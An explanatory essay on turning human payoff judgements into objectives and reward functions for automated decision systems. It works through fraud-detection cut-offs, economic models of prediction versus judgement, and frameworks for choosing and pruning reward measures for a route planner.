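# Specifying objectives for automated decision systems: how human payoff judgement becomes a reward function

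## Why a prediction is not yet a decision

An automated decision system is a computer system that picks an action and carries it out without a person checking each case, as when a bank's system approves a card payment. Its builders therefore have to decide beforehand how good or bad each outcome would be, and write that down in a form a computer can calculate with. The result is the system's objective, which is what it is set to maximise or minimise.

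An objective cannot come from data alone. A bank may have records of millions of past payments and a very good statistical model of which were fraudulent, and still not know whether to approve a payment with a 15% chance of fraud. That depends on how much the bank loses from a fraud and how much it loses by turning away an honest customer.

### Four payoffs and a cut-off

When a payment arrives, the bank has two possible actions: approve or refuse. The payment is either legitimate or fraudulent, and the bank does not know which when it has to act. A fact of this kind, which matters to the decision and which the decision-maker does not know for certain, is the state. The payoff function is the rule for how good each action would be in each state. Economists write it u(x, θ), where x is the action and θ (theta) the state. With two actions and two states it is a table of four numbers. Suppose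 the bank fills it in like this, in dollars:

| | Payment is legitimate | Payment is fraudulent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve | +2 | −100 |
| Refuse | −10 | 0 |

The bank earns a fee of 2 when it approves an honest payment and loses 100 when it approves a fraudulent one. It neither gains nor loses when it blocks a fraudulent payment, but it loses 10 when it blocks an honest one, because the customer is annoyed and may move to another bank.

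Prediction means using data to estimate which state holds. Here a model takes in the amount, the shop, the time of day and the cardholder's history, and produces a chance of fraud, p. The expected payoff of each action is then the average of its two entries, weighted by how likely each state is:

- Approve: 2(1 − p) − 100p = 2 − 102p
- Refuse: −10(1 − p) + 0p = −10 + 10p

Approving is better when 2 − 102p is greater than −10 + 10p, which simplifies to p < 12/112. The bank should therefore approve if the chance of fraud is below about 10.7%. A rule like this, which turns a prediction into an action, is called a decision rule.

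The 12 is the gap between the payoffs of the right and wrong actions when the payment is legitimate (2 against −10). The 100 added to it in the denominator is the same gap when the payment is fraudulent (0 against −100). In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, the computer scientist Charles Elkan (2001) derives the general formula for two actions and two states, which is the first gap divided by the sum of the two. He also points out that it can be rational to refuse a large payment that is most likely legitimate. The bank refuses the 15% payment, for example, even though it is 85% likely to be legitimate, because approving it has an expected payoff of −13.3 and refusing it −8.5.

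Now suppose the bank revises its estimate of the cost of refusing an honest customer. It had set this at 10 by assuming that one in twenty of these customers closes their account and that an account is worth 200. It now thinks three in twenty is closer, which raises the cost to 30 and the cut-off to 32/132, or about 24%. Approving the payment with a 15% chance of fraud still has an expected payoff of −13.3, but refusing it now has an expected payoff of −25.5, so the bank approves it. The fraud model and its estimate are unchanged, but the bank now approves every payment with a chance of fraud between 10.7% and 24%, which it would previously have refused.

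A bank that never writes down a payoff table still ends up using a cut-off. Elkan notes that standard learning methods, which aim to classify as many cases correctly as possible, in effect set it at 50%. That is right only if the two gaps are equal, meaning that wrongly refusing a customer is exactly as bad as letting a fraud through. With the original table, a bank using the 50% cut-off would approve a payment with a 40% chance of fraud, for an expected payoff of −38.8, compared with −6 for refusing it.

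The table is also easy to fill in wrongly. Elkan advises measuring every entry from the same baseline, the bank's position just before it decides. Suppose someone reasons that wrongly refusing a customer costs 10 in goodwill plus 2 in lost fees, and enters −12. This counts the fee twice, because the +2 for approving already includes it, and the cut-off rises to 14/114, or 12.3%.

Elkan's example comes from the German credit dataset, a public collection of loan applications with a table of costs: 1 for denying a good customer, 5 for lending to a bad one, and 0 for the other two outcomes. Elkan objects that denying a loan leaves the bank with the same cash whoever the applicant was, so the two entries for denial must be equal. The 1 is forgone profit, measured from a different baseline than the 0 for denying a bad customer. He is right about the accounting, and the table gives wrong results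 when someone adds up costs over different groups of customers. But the lending decisions stay the same, because the difference between lending and denying is still correct for each type of customer. With either table, the bank should deny a loan when the probability that the customer is bad exceeds one in six.

### Where the payoffs come from

Textbook decision theory begins with the table already filled in. The decision-maker receives a signal s (the fraud model's output, say), updates the probabilities of the states to F(θ|s), and solves

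max over x in X of ∫ u(x, θ) dF(θ|s)

where X is the set of available actions. The integral is a probability-weighted average, and for card payments it comes down to the two sums above. Better prediction improves F. The payoff function u is simply there from the start.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb drop that assumption in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2019). In their account, a person has to work out u for each pairing of an action with a state whose payoff is not already plain, which takes time or effort. They call this work judgement (payoff judgement in their later writing) and build a formal model of when it is worth doing.

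Radiology is their main illustration. Software might report that a mass in a patient's liver has a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. Someone still has to judge how much a biopsy and doing nothing are each worth in each of those three states. The scan contains none of these six payoffs, and it isn't obvious who should supply them. It could be the radiologist, or a physician later in the patient's care who knows the patient.

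Agrawal and colleagues treat the line between prediction and judgement as absolute. They explicitly assume that only humans can judge, because an AI had no way, outside some rudimentary experiments, to work out a utility function that resides with people. This assumption looks too strong even for the card payments. A bank with good records could estimate the share of refused customers who close their accounts, just as it estimates fraud, so part of what goes into the −10 is prediction. The rest is harder to get from records, such as whether to count the embarrassment of a customer who stays, or how many years of lost business to include.

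Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb have since conceded, in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), that generative AI provides aspects of judgement. A language model can produce a figure for the cost of refusing a customer, but someone at the bank still has to decide whether to adopt it.

Andrea Prat (2019), in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"*, thinks almost all economists, computer scientists and decision scientists assume a known payoff function, and that this assumption is highly unrealistic. Prat gives the example of university admissions. Universities have data on past applicants and on the grades of those who enrolled. Setting aside the missing grades of applicants who were turned down or went elsewhere, a model could probably predict an applicant's grades fairly well.

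The university does not know how much it gains by admitting a person with high predicted grades. Its long-run payoff depends on whether its graduates become inspiring, successful and ethical people who add to its reputation and finances. Prat expects some connection between grades and these outcomes, but nobody is sure what it is. The bank at least knows which four numbers it needs, and can start with rough ones. If an admissions office tried to draw up the same table, its prediction would be about grades, while its payoffs would depend on what sort of person the applicant becomes. The office could put the grade average in the payoff column and let the system run, but it would then be judging, quite possibly without anyone intending it, that the university's purpose is to produce good grades.

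Prat concludes that big data cannot answer such questions and suggests retrospective studies guided by theory, or qualitative methods. A retrospective study of graduates also uses data, so Prat and a keen data scientist may disagree less than it seems. But the results would take decades, and someone would first have to say which kinds of success to look for.

### Seeing what else could be done

The 2025 paper also separates payoff judgement from "opportunity judgment", the ability to see where someone could start a process or improve one. In its example of payoff judgement, a physician must turn a diagnosis into a treatment. In the model, the physician manages this with probability α, which multiplies the whole benefit of treating, so even a perfect diagnosis is worth nothing to a physician who cannot act on it. In its example of opportunity judgement, a product designer using drafting software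 notices that a design could be better. If the designer no longer notices such opportunities, the design stops improving, however fast the software is.

In the model, better tools always make opportunity judgement more valuable. They usually make payoff judgement more valuable too, but not always, because a person with a good tool puts in less effort, which can reduce accuracy.

The bank uses payoff judgement to fill in the table. It might use opportunity judgement to notice a third option, which is to hold the payment and text the customer to ask. Suppose that a text always exposes a fraud, and that its payoff is +1 on a legitimate payment (the fee, less some nuisance) and −1 on a fraud. Its expected payoff is then 1 − 2p. With the original payoffs, texting is better than approving when the chance of fraud is above 1%, and better than refusing when it is below about 92%, so it is the best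 action over almost the whole range. Estimating the original four payoffs more carefully would not have revealed this option, and a system that maximises over a list of actions cannot choose one that is missing from the list.

### Before the prediction or after it

In a 2017 article for Harvard Business Review, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb named the work of supplying payoffs to machines "reward function engineering". They define it as determining the rewards to various actions, given the predictions that an AI makes. The article also appeared in The Irish Times as *Rise of AI will raise importance of good human judgment*.

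The term "reward function" comes from reinforcement learning, a technique in which a computer learns by trial and error to take actions that earn a high score. A reward function is an objective that assigns a number to what happens at each step in a sequence of decisions. For example, the bank's system might hold a payment, text the customer, and then either release the money or block the card. A reward function would score each of those steps, and the system would choose actions to maximize the total.

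A loss function is a different kind of objective, which engineers use to train a predictor. It assigns a penalty to each error, such as the squared difference between the predicted chance of fraud (0.15) and the actual outcome (1 for fraud, 0 for no fraud). The bank's system may well use both a loss function to train the fraud model and a payoff table to determine what to do with the model's output. The loss function need not involve money, although engineers can build the cost of errors into training as well.

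The 2017 article describes two ways to determine payoffs. In one, people program the rewards before any prediction arrives, so the machine can act at once. With the payoff table, for example, the bank sets four numbers and the system applies them to every payment that night. In the other, programming the rewards in advance is too difficult, so a person waits for the prediction and then works out the payoff. For example, a customer of thirty years might send $40,000 to a car dealer abroad, with a 15% chance of fraud. The standard figures of −100 and −10 are clearly wrong for this payment, and an analyst who picks up the phone can consider what harm a mistake would do in this particular case.

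Waiting for the prediction saves people from thinking about states that did not arise, as the 2019 paper explains. However, someone has to be there every time. A bank can combine the two approaches, with code for ordinary payments and analysts for unusual ones, but only the coded approach gives a system that acts by itself.

### A payoff for every state

To act with no human input, then, a system needs its payoffs early, and it needs all of them. Agrawal and colleagues note in 2019 that a plan as good as maximising the payoff requires a judgement for each state that might arise. They explain self-driving vehicles in these terms. Prediction made it possible to recognise the situation on the road, and engineers could already describe what the car should do in each situation. (That the second part was "relatively straightforward", as they put it, seems generous.)

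Their 2025 paper adds that judgement fixed in advance will usually fall short of what a person would bring to the particular case. It counts financial fraud detection among the early successes of automation because the judgement required was minimal and stable. Prat, however, uses the same example to show how little a bank knows about the long-term cost of its errors. Both claims can be true, because approving and refusing are simple actions, the same few states recur every day, and a bank can run for a long time on rough payoffs that are stable but possibly wrong.

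A rule can generate payoffs from the size of the payment, so nobody has to write out each one by hand. In Elkan's version of the card problem, approving a legitimate payment of x dollars earns 0.02x, and approving a fraudulent one loses x. Refusing an honest customer loses $20, and refusing a fraud gains $20, since it may prevent further fraud and lead to an arrest. The cut-off can then be calculated for any amount, and is about 15.5% for a $100 payment and 3.8% for a $1,000 one. The $20 gain for refusing a fraud is a judgement, and in the bank's table catching a thief was worth nothing.

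Such a rule does not cover a state its builders left out. Suppose a caller persuades a customer to pay a swindler. Because the cardholder made the payment, a model trained to spot stolen cards will probably give it a low chance of fraud, and the system will approve it and count a gain of 2, although the customer may have lost their savings and the bank may have to refund them. An analyst reviewing the payment could stop and work out what approval is worth in that situation. If no analyst is involved, the builders need to have already added a third column to the table, or a default for payments that fit neither of the first two, and choosing the default also requires a judgement about payoffs.

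## Deciding which payoffs to settle in advance

Working out a payoff takes time, and a bank could spend years on situations that will never arise. People don't plan for everything. *Thinking Ahead* (Bolton and Faure-Grimaud, 2009) presents an economic model of a person who can think about decisions before they arise, though thinking takes time. This person starts with the important decisions and leaves the rest until they come up. The builders of an automated system also have to set priorities, but they can defer a decision only if someone will be there to make it when it comes up.

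Agrawal and colleagues adapted this approach in their 2019 chapter to ask when payoff judgement is worth the time it takes, and how the answer changes once a machine can predict the state.

### A safe action and a risky one

Suppose a bank's system flags an unusual payment. Either the customer is travelling (a 60% chance) or a relative is using the card with permission (40%). The bank can phone the customer before releasing the money, which is worth 7 under either explanation, or release the money at once, which is worth either 10 or 0. The bank doesn't know which, because it has never thought the matter through. Releasing a relative's payment, for example, spares everyone a phone call but might lead to a dispute that the bank would lose.

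In the model, the safe action has a payoff of S = 7 in every state. The risky action has a payoff of R = 10 or r = 0, depending on the state. The probability of the first state (travelling) is μ = 0.6. Before anyone has thought about the risky action's payoff in a given state, the chance that it is R is v = 0.5. This chance is separate from the probability of the state, so even if the bank knew for certain that the customer was travelling, it would still see only a 50% chance that releasing the money was right.

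The bank can spend an hour thinking about one state. With probability λ it finds out what the risky action pays there, and otherwise it can try again the next hour. Each hour of delay multiplies the eventual payoff by a discount factor, δ = 0.95. Adding up the chances of finishing in the first hour, the second, and so on gives

q = λ + (1 − λ)δλ + (1 − λ)²δ²λ + … = λ/(1 − δ(1 − λ))

Agrawal and colleagues treat q, the average share of a payoff that remains after the wait, as the effective quality of judgement. It is about 0.99 when λ = 0.8 and about 0.90 when λ = 0.3.

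They make two assumptions about the payoffs:

- **Safe default:** vR + (1 − v)r ≤ S. A bank that has done no thinking should phone. Here the left side is 5 and the right side is 7.
- **Judgement insufficient:** the larger of μR + (1 − μ)r and μr + (1 − μ)R is at most S. If the bank learns that releasing is right in one state and wrong in the other, it should still phone unless it knows which state it is in. Here the two figures are 6 and 4, both below 7.

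The second assumption ensures that prediction always has some use. If phoning were worth only 5.5, the bank could learn that releasing was right for travellers and wrong for relatives, and then release every such payment for an average payoff of 6 without predicting anything.

### Thinking without a prediction

If the bank cannot tell which explanation is true, it should consider travelling first, because that is the likelier one. Half the time, it will find that releasing has a payoff of 0 in that case. It should then phone without considering relatives, because nothing it could learn about them would change its decision. Even if releasing a relative's payment had a payoff of 10, releasing would be worth only 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average.

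The other half of the time, the bank finds that releasing has a payoff of 10 if the customer is travelling. The expected payoff of releasing is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8, which is better than phoning. The bank can release the money immediately, which Agrawal and colleagues call strategy J1, or go on to think about relatives, which they call J2. If releasing has a payoff of 10 in that case too, the bank is certain to get 10. If not, the expected payoff of releasing is only 6, and the bank should phone instead.

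Their Proposition 1 rules out everything else. It is never optimal to insist on judging both states whatever the first one shows, or to carry on after finding that the safe action is better in the first. The payoffs of the two remaining strategies are

- J1: q(0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 7) = 7.5q
- J2: q(0.5 × 8.5q + 0.5 × 7) = 4.25q² + 3.5q

The 8.5 is vR + (1 − v)S, the average payoff of someone who knows the best action in the actual state. It has an extra q because the bank has to wait a second time.

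With a prediction, the bank learns the state before it starts thinking, so it thinks only about that state. Its payoff is then 8.5q, or 7 if it decides that thinking isn't worth the delay.

| | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phone without thinking | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Think about travelling only (J1) | 6.72 | 7.41 |
| Think about relatives too, if travelling looks good (J2) | 6.54 | 7.60 |
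| Predict the state, then think about it | 7.61 | 8.40 |

A fast thinker gets 7.60 without help. A slow thinker would lose more from the delay than it would gain from a better decision, so it phones every time and gets 7. With a prediction, it gets 7.61, about what the fast thinker gets alone.

A prediction is worth nothing to a bank that has not thought about the payoffs. Even if the bank knows for certain that the customer is travelling, it values releasing the money at 5 on average, so it still phones.

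### When prediction makes judgement more valuable

Two things are complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if it makes the other less valuable. Under Proposition 2 of the chapter, prediction and judgement are complements when q is below a threshold and substitutes when q is above it. The threshold is the value of q at which someone with no prediction would start to use J2. In the example, the threshold is 8/8.5, or about 0.94, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.44.

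The gap between the payoffs with and without a prediction shows why. If λ is below about 0.19, thinking is too slow to be worthwhile even when the state is known, so the prediction has no value. Its value then rises with λ, to 0.61 at λ = 0.3 and a peak of 0.94 at the threshold. It then falls, to 0.79 at λ = 0.8 and 0.75 when thinking is instant, because someone who thinks quickly has time to consider both states and so has less need to be told which one holds.

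Agrawal and colleagues summarise this result by saying that the two are complements as long as judgement isn't too difficult. That fits the bottom of the range, where judgement is so difficult that nobody attempts it, but it omits the proposition's other limit, which is that the two also stop being complements when judgement is easy.

What the person is looking for also matters. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) considers hidden features of a case that make the risky action better or worse than usual. Suppose the risky action pays 10 in a good state and 0 in a bad one, the two states are equally likely, and the safe action pays 7. In 20% of cases a hidden opportunity raises the 10 to 15, and in another 20% a hidden cost lowers it to 5.

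Without a prediction, the decision-maker takes the safe action by default. Spotting a hidden cost doesn't change that decision, but spotting an opportunity raises the average payoff of the risky action to 7.5, so this ability is worth 0.5 × 20% = 0.1 per case. With a perfect prediction, the decision-maker already takes the risky action in every good state, so spotting an opportunity doesn't change the decision. Spotting a hidden cost saves 2 in a fifth of the good states, which is worth 0.2 per case. A bank that installs a very good fraud model should therefore ask its analysts to look for reasons not to release payments that the model classes as legitimate.

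### Frequent states, rare states and those in between

Real systems face far more than two states. In the many-state version of the model, a machine can identify some states exactly, but for the rest it can report only that one of them holds. Agrawal and colleagues then speculate, as they put it, about who would handle which states.

The most frequent states come up so often that people already know the best action, and engineers can program it. Engineers can also program a safe default for rare states that the machine cannot tell apart, which is the best available plan because nobody can tailor an action to each one. The states in between are ones that the machine can identify but that arise too seldom for anyone to have settled the payoffs, so a person judges the payoffs when such a state occurs.

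Suppose the three groups make up 70%, 10% and 20% of cases, and the slow thinker with λ = 0.3 handles the last group.

| States | Share of cases | What happens | Average payoff | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frequent | 0.7 | System takes the known best action | 8.50 | 5.95 |
| In between | 0.2 | Person judges after the prediction | 7.61 | 1.52 |
| Unpredictable | 0.1 | System takes the default | 7.00 | 0.70 |

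The total is about 8.17. If the bank dismissed the person and applied the default to the in-between states, it would get 8.05, so the person adds only 0.12 to the average. The system already acts alone in 80% of cases.

This goes against the common view in economics that people will keep the most complex tasks, a view Agrawal and colleagues attribute to Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. If a task is so complex that no one can tell which state holds, a person has nothing to think about, and a machine can apply a default just as well.

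The argument depends on how safe the default is. In the model, the safe action has the same payoff of 7 in every state, but a self-driving car that stops whenever it can't identify its surroundings may stop on a motorway, where stopping is dangerous. The argument also requires the machine to detect when it is in an unidentified state. In the earlier card example, the system would not classify the payment to a swindler as an unidentified state, so it would treat it as one of the frequent ones.

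Better prediction can create more work for people. Suppose an improved model can identify half of the previously unpredictable states. These cases, 5% of the total, now go to a person. The person's share of the work rises from 20% to 25%, and the average payoff rises by 0.03. The bank can then study what people decide in these cases and program the answers. If it does this for 10% of all cases, the average payoff rises by a further 0.09 and the person's share drops to 15%.

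Agrawal and colleagues compare choosing which states to think through with Jean Tirole's account of contracts, in which the parties leave out contingencies that would take too much effort to foresee. They use the same split to discuss contracts and the boundaries of firms.

### Learning payoffs from experience

The three-way split does not quite fit the model it came from, because the split requires people to remember the payoffs they have learned. In the basic version of the model, Agrawal and colleagues assume that the decision-maker forgets a payoff as soon as the decision is over and has to work it out again next time, so nobody could program the payoffs for frequent states.

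In *Human Judgment and AI Pricing*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) model people who learn payoffs only by experiencing a state, and who remember what they learn. Each period a machine identifies the state, and with probability λ the person learns the risky action's payoff in that state. People cannot learn a state's payoffs without knowing they are in it, so prediction helps them form judgements as well as act on them.

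With two equally likely states, λ = 0.3 and the other numbers as before, a beginner with access to predictions can expect payoffs equivalent to 8.23 per period, compared with 7 for someone who always takes the safe action and 8.5 for someone who already knows everything.

People can also learn from experience that they don't need predictions. When v = 0.5, a quarter of people will eventually find that the risky action is better in both states, and another quarter will find that the safe action is. Both groups can then do the same thing every time and cancel their subscription to the prediction service. The paper mostly examines how this affects the seller, who has to keep the price low enough that customers don't give up partway through learning. It suggests that a bank designing an objective could check whether any plausible payoffs would lead it to act differently in two states before paying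 for predictions that distinguish them.

The paper also considers experiments, in which the person tries the risky action in a known state. Each trial gives up 7 − 5 = 2 on average, which is worthwhile with these numbers. But suppose the bad outcome has a payoff of −100 instead of 0, like approving a fraud in the bank's original table. The risky action is then worth −45 on average, so one trial gives up 52. Knowing the best action in both states forever would be worth only 1.5 more per period than always playing safe, or 30 in total after discounting, so the bank should never run the experiment. It would have to learn the payoffs of dangerous actions by thinking them through or from other people's accidents.

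### The missing cost of writing it down

None of these models includes the step in which someone turns a judgement into code, although automation depends on it. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge this at the end of the 2019 chapter and suggest that future work might relate this step to the accumulation of experience. In the three-way split, the number of programmed states is taken as given.

The model can still show what a bank would gain by programming one more state. The average payoff is 7.61 when the slow thinker (λ = 0.3) handles a case and 8.5 when the system already has the right answer, so settling the payoff in advance adds 0.89 each time the state arises. That is 890 a year for a state that arises 1,000 times a year, and less than 1 for a state that arises once. With the fast thinker the gain is only about 0.1 each time, so there is much less reason to settle the payoff in advance.

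The bank would have to compare this saving with the cost of working out the payoff carefully enough to rely on it, programming it, and revising it when circumstances change. It is hard to generalize about these costs, but they are probably large for a payoff that depends on details of the case, such as how long the customer has been with the bank. The saving is also this size only if someone is available to judge the case. If the system has to act alone, it will use the default in any state that hasn't been programmed, so settling the payoff in advance is worth 1.5 each time, however quickly a person could have judged the case.

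### Better tools for the person

Agrawal and colleagues (2025) model payoff judgement as the probability α that a person can use successful work. A tool becomes more valuable as α rises if and only if it makes success more likely once the person has adjusted their effort.

That condition can fail. In one version that Agrawal and colleagues use, the chance of success for a person of standard skill is the square root of effort plus tool quality, and each unit of effort reduces the net benefit by 1. Suppose a success is worth 2 and α is 0.8. Without the tool, the person's best effort is 0.64, the chance of success is 80%, and the net benefit is 0.64. With a tool of quality 0.3, the person cuts effort by 0.3 to 0.34, so the chance of success stays at 80% and the net benefit rises to 0.94. Someone with an α of 0.9 would also gain 0.3, so better payoff judgement does not change the tool's value.

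They reach a different result for a physician who uses a diagnostic tool, with a more general cost of effort that rises increasingly steeply. The physician still puts in less effort, but diagnoses become more accurate, so the tool is worth most to a physician who is good at choosing treatments.

The paper then compares a person using a tool with a fully automated system, whose builders fixed its payoff judgement in advance. Suppose the system keeps 90% of the person's payoff judgement, succeeds 80% of the time and costs 0.02 to run. Its net benefit is 0.8 × 0.72 × 2 − 0.02 = 1.13, compared with 0.94 for the person with the tool. But if the tool's quality doubles to 0.6, the person's net benefit rises to 1.24, and automation is no longer the better choice. Agrawal and colleagues call this a paradox because better technology makes full automation less attractive.

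Automation is at a further disadvantage in tasks that involve repeated improvement, because a system that is less likely to detect each new opportunity also stops improving sooner. Suppose a person has an 80% chance of detecting each opportunity, the system's chance is 10% lower, at 72%, and the discount factor is 0.95. The system then needs a net benefit about 1.46 times as large per opportunity to break even with the person.

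The paradox depends on the automated system staying the same while the person's tool improves, which seems unlikely when both run on the same technology. If the improvement also raises the automated system's success rate from 80% to 90%, its net benefit is 1.28 and it moves back ahead. The paper gives examples of slow automation, such as AT&T taking nearly a century to fully automate its telephone switching, but the delays could have many other causes. The more reliable conclusion is that automation has to make up for whatever judgement it loses, and that the loss will be greatest where cases differ most from one another.

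### Does the judge have to be human?

None of the propositions in the 2019 model requires the assumption that only people can judge. They all depend on how quickly judgement arrives, whoever supplies it. Agrawal and colleagues say in a footnote that they need the assumption only to draw conclusions about what humans are comparatively good at. If a machine could judge a new case correctly and at once, q would be 1, and the in-between states would no longer have to wait for a person to judge them.

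*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* makes the assumption nearly true by definition. Agrawal and colleagues define judgement as an intervention that people cannot describe, since anything they could describe might become part of what the machine predicts. They accept that this definition makes sense only at a single moment, because each time a person overrules the machine, it gains an example to learn from. They expect this learning to be limited where events are rare, privacy rules keep data from the machine, or workers have reason to sabotage the training of their replacement. Those limits are plausible but will affect some decisions much more than others. The first two, for example, would probably matter little at a bank that owns its records and whose analysts overrule its system every day.

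A language model can now offer an opinion on almost any payoff within seconds, so speed is no longer much of an obstacle. Accuracy is harder to include in these models of judgement, because they all assume that a person who reaches a judgement is always right. Agrawal and colleagues note that real human judgement has biases.

Suppose a machine instantly judges the payoff of releasing a payment, and is right with the same probability a whether the true payoff is 10 or 0. Following its advice is then worth 5a + 3.5 on average. It has to be right more than 70% of the time to do better than always phoning, and about 82% of the time to match the slow but infallible person, who gets 7.61. If the bad outcome has a payoff of −100 instead of 0, the machine has to be right more than 98% of the time to match that person. To measure the machine's accuracy, the bank would need a set of cases whose payoffs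 someone had already judged correctly.

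## Turning aims into quantities the system can measure

The bank could write its payoffs in dollars because it already counts dollars, but most aims have no ready-made unit. A company that builds a self-driving car wants safe journeys, and a hospital wants to help the patients who need it most, but a computer can maximise only a quantity. Someone has to list the aims, find a quantity to stand for each one, and drop any quantity that duplicates another.

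### Listing the aims

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney argues in *Value-Focused Thinking* that people should first list what they care about, then ask why they care about each item. He says they usually start with the available options instead, and consider what they want only when weighing the pros and cons.

Keeney's example is an oil pipeline. Following safety procedures matters because it leads to sound construction, sound construction matters because it prevents accidents, and accidents matter because they kill people and damage the environment. The reasoning stops there because people care about loss of life for its own sake. Keeney calls such an aim a "fundamental objective" and calls the earlier aims "means objectives".

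Only the fundamental objectives belong in the final evaluation. If the company credited a design for both following procedures and the lives those procedures save, it would count the same benefit twice, as the bank did with its lost fee. An automated system would also be rewarded for following the procedures where they save nobody.

The chain of "why" questions ends in different places for different people. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, note that some students value knowledge for itself, while others want it only for the salary it brings. Asking "why" once more can also change what to measure. A passenger may want a short trip only to catch a flight, and the quantity to measure is then the chance of arriving before the gate closes.

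People are bad at the first step, listing what they want. Bond and his co-authors ran three studies with business students. In one, 28 students choosing a summer internship had a week to think about their objectives and list them. They then saw a list of 29 possible objectives and ticked the ones that mattered to them. They ticked 14.8 on average, but their own lists had included only 6.8 of these. On a scale of 1 to 9, they rated the importance of the objectives they had missed at 6.8 and the ones they had thought of at 7.4. In an earlier study of 62 students, 71% had missed at least one of their own top five.

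Some students may have ticked objectives just because they sounded sensible, so "half" could be an overestimate. But the high ratings suggest that many of the omissions were real.

Asking "why" only partly helps, because it starts from the aims already on the list. Keeney therefore advises people to double their first list, and to imagine particular options and ask what is good or bad about each. He also recommends questioning people separately, because people in a group tend to anchor on what the others have mentioned.

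### Measures for a route planner

Shi and Knox (2026) build on Keeney's approach in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* to help people who are not experts in reinforcement learning write reward functions. Their example is a system that plans and drives a route.

| Initial aims | Fundamental aim | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid traffic, avoid construction | Minimise time | Trip duration in seconds |
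| Avoid tolls, take fuel-efficient routes | Minimise cost | Trip cost in dollars |
| Drive safely | Minimise collisions | Peak acceleration or jerk |
| Drive smoothly | Minimise passenger discomfort | Passenger satisfaction score |

*Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* divides measures into natural, constructed and proxy ones. Trip duration is a natural measure of time. The satisfaction score is a constructed measure, because someone must devise its scale. Peak acceleration is a proxy measure that stands in for collisions. By the paper's criteria, a measure should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational (practical to obtain) and understandable. Peak acceleration is operational, because a cheap sensor can record it, but it is not a direct measure of collisions.

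Acceleration here includes braking, and jerk is how quickly acceleration changes. Both usually jump when a car hits something solid, and a car that brakes and turns gently may also crash less often, so there is some reason to choose them. But a 1,500 kg car that hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 30 km/h slows by only about 0.4 metres per second. If the impact lasts a tenth of a second, the average deceleration is about 4 m/s², compared with about 8 m/s² for emergency braking. A system designed to keep peak acceleration low could therefore hit the pedestrian rather than brake hard.

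The measure also doesn't count crashes that the car causes between other vehicles. Because it records only the worst moment of a trip, once the car has made one hard stop, a later stop that is no harder doesn't change the result.

When a system could exploit a measure, Shi and Knox recommend using several at once, so that the system can do well on all of them only by behaving roughly as intended. Adding the closest distance to any pedestrian would help here. A direct count of collisions would help more, and a training simulator can easily supply one. Peak acceleration might be more useful as a measure of passenger discomfort.

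### Dropping redundant measures

Each measure takes resources to collect, and the first list usually has more measures than the designers need. Shi and Knox shorten the list with a causal graph, a diagram with a dot for each measure and an arrow from each cause to its effect. The arrows must not form a loop, so if two measures affect each other, the designers keep only the arrow that starts from the one they can measure first.

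The designers then mark the measures that the reward function must account for, and look for a selection that covers them all and uses few resources. A selection covers a measure if it includes that measure or covers all of the measure's direct causes. The only way to cover a measure with no causes in the graph is to include it.

Suppose a planner must account for trip cost and emissions. Tolls and fuel use together determine trip cost, and fuel use alone determines emissions. Shi and Knox give no data collection costs for their example, so assume costs of 5 for trip cost, 4 for emissions, 3 for fuel use and 1 for tolls.

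| Selection | Cost | Covers trip cost? | Covers emissions? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trip cost and emissions | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Trip cost and fuel use | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Tolls and fuel use | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Fuel use only | 3 | No, tolls are missing | Yes |

The best choice is tolls and fuel use, the cheapest selection that covers both.

With hundreds of measures, nobody could check every selection by hand. Shi and Knox prove that the problem is equivalent to one about water pipes. Water enters at every measure with no causes and flows along the arrows to the measures that the designers marked. Including a measure closes a valve there, at that measure's cost. The cheapest valid selection is the cheapest set of valves that stops all the water, and standard algorithms can find it quickly. For designers who are unsure of some costs or causes, Shi and Knox suggest a rougher method that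 starts with all the marked measures and swaps expensive ones for cheaper causes until the total fits the budget.

### Can a cause replace its outcome?

Replacing trip cost with tolls and fuel use is safe if trip cost is the tolls plus the fuel at a known price. The only causal link Shi and Knox give in the route example is much less reliable. They observe that trip time and collisions affect each other, but they keep the arrow from trip time to collisions because trip time can be measured first.

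Suppose the graph contains no other cause of collisions. By the definition of coverage, any selection that includes trip time also covers collisions. The planner needs trip time anyway, so the cheapest selection leaves out the collision measure. The reward function then gives faster trips a higher reward but has no term for the crashes that fast driving causes. The passenger satisfaction score might reflect some of this harm, but passengers may well be happy with a dangerous trip that ended safely.

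Adjusting the weight on trip time doesn't solve the problem. In Shi and Knox's framework, the reward is a sum of the chosen measures, each multiplied by a fixed weight. Suppose the passenger's time is worth $0.50 a minute, and the planner can drive the same route at three speeds:

| Trip duration | Cost of time | Expected cost of collisions | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | $7.50 | $5.00 | $12.50 |
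| 20 minutes | $10.00 | $1.00 | $11.00 |
| 30 minutes | $15.00 | $0.20 | $15.20 |

The 20-minute trip is best. But if trip time is the only term, the planner chooses 15 minutes when shorter trips score higher and 30 minutes when longer ones do, so no weight makes it choose 20. Shi and Knox allow a term to be a curved function of a measure, which could fix this, but someone would have to work out how collision risk varies with trip time.

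A fuller graph would show other causes of collisions, such as the weather and how closely the car follows the one in front. The planner would then have to account for all of these or measure collisions directly. The graph protects against the mistake only if the designers think of every important cause. Even then, the causes may interact. For example, speed is more dangerous in the rain, which a sum with one weight for speed and another for rain cannot express.

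Engineers can instead keep the outcome in the objective and predict it from its causes. *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* explores a version of this, in which a decision-maker receives a list of measures, models how they affect her real objectives, and then states her preferences over the objectives themselves. The route planner could similarly estimate the chance of a collision from speed, road and weather, and its objective could penalise that chance. The engineers would still have to predict collisions accurately, but they could check their predictions against records of real crashes.

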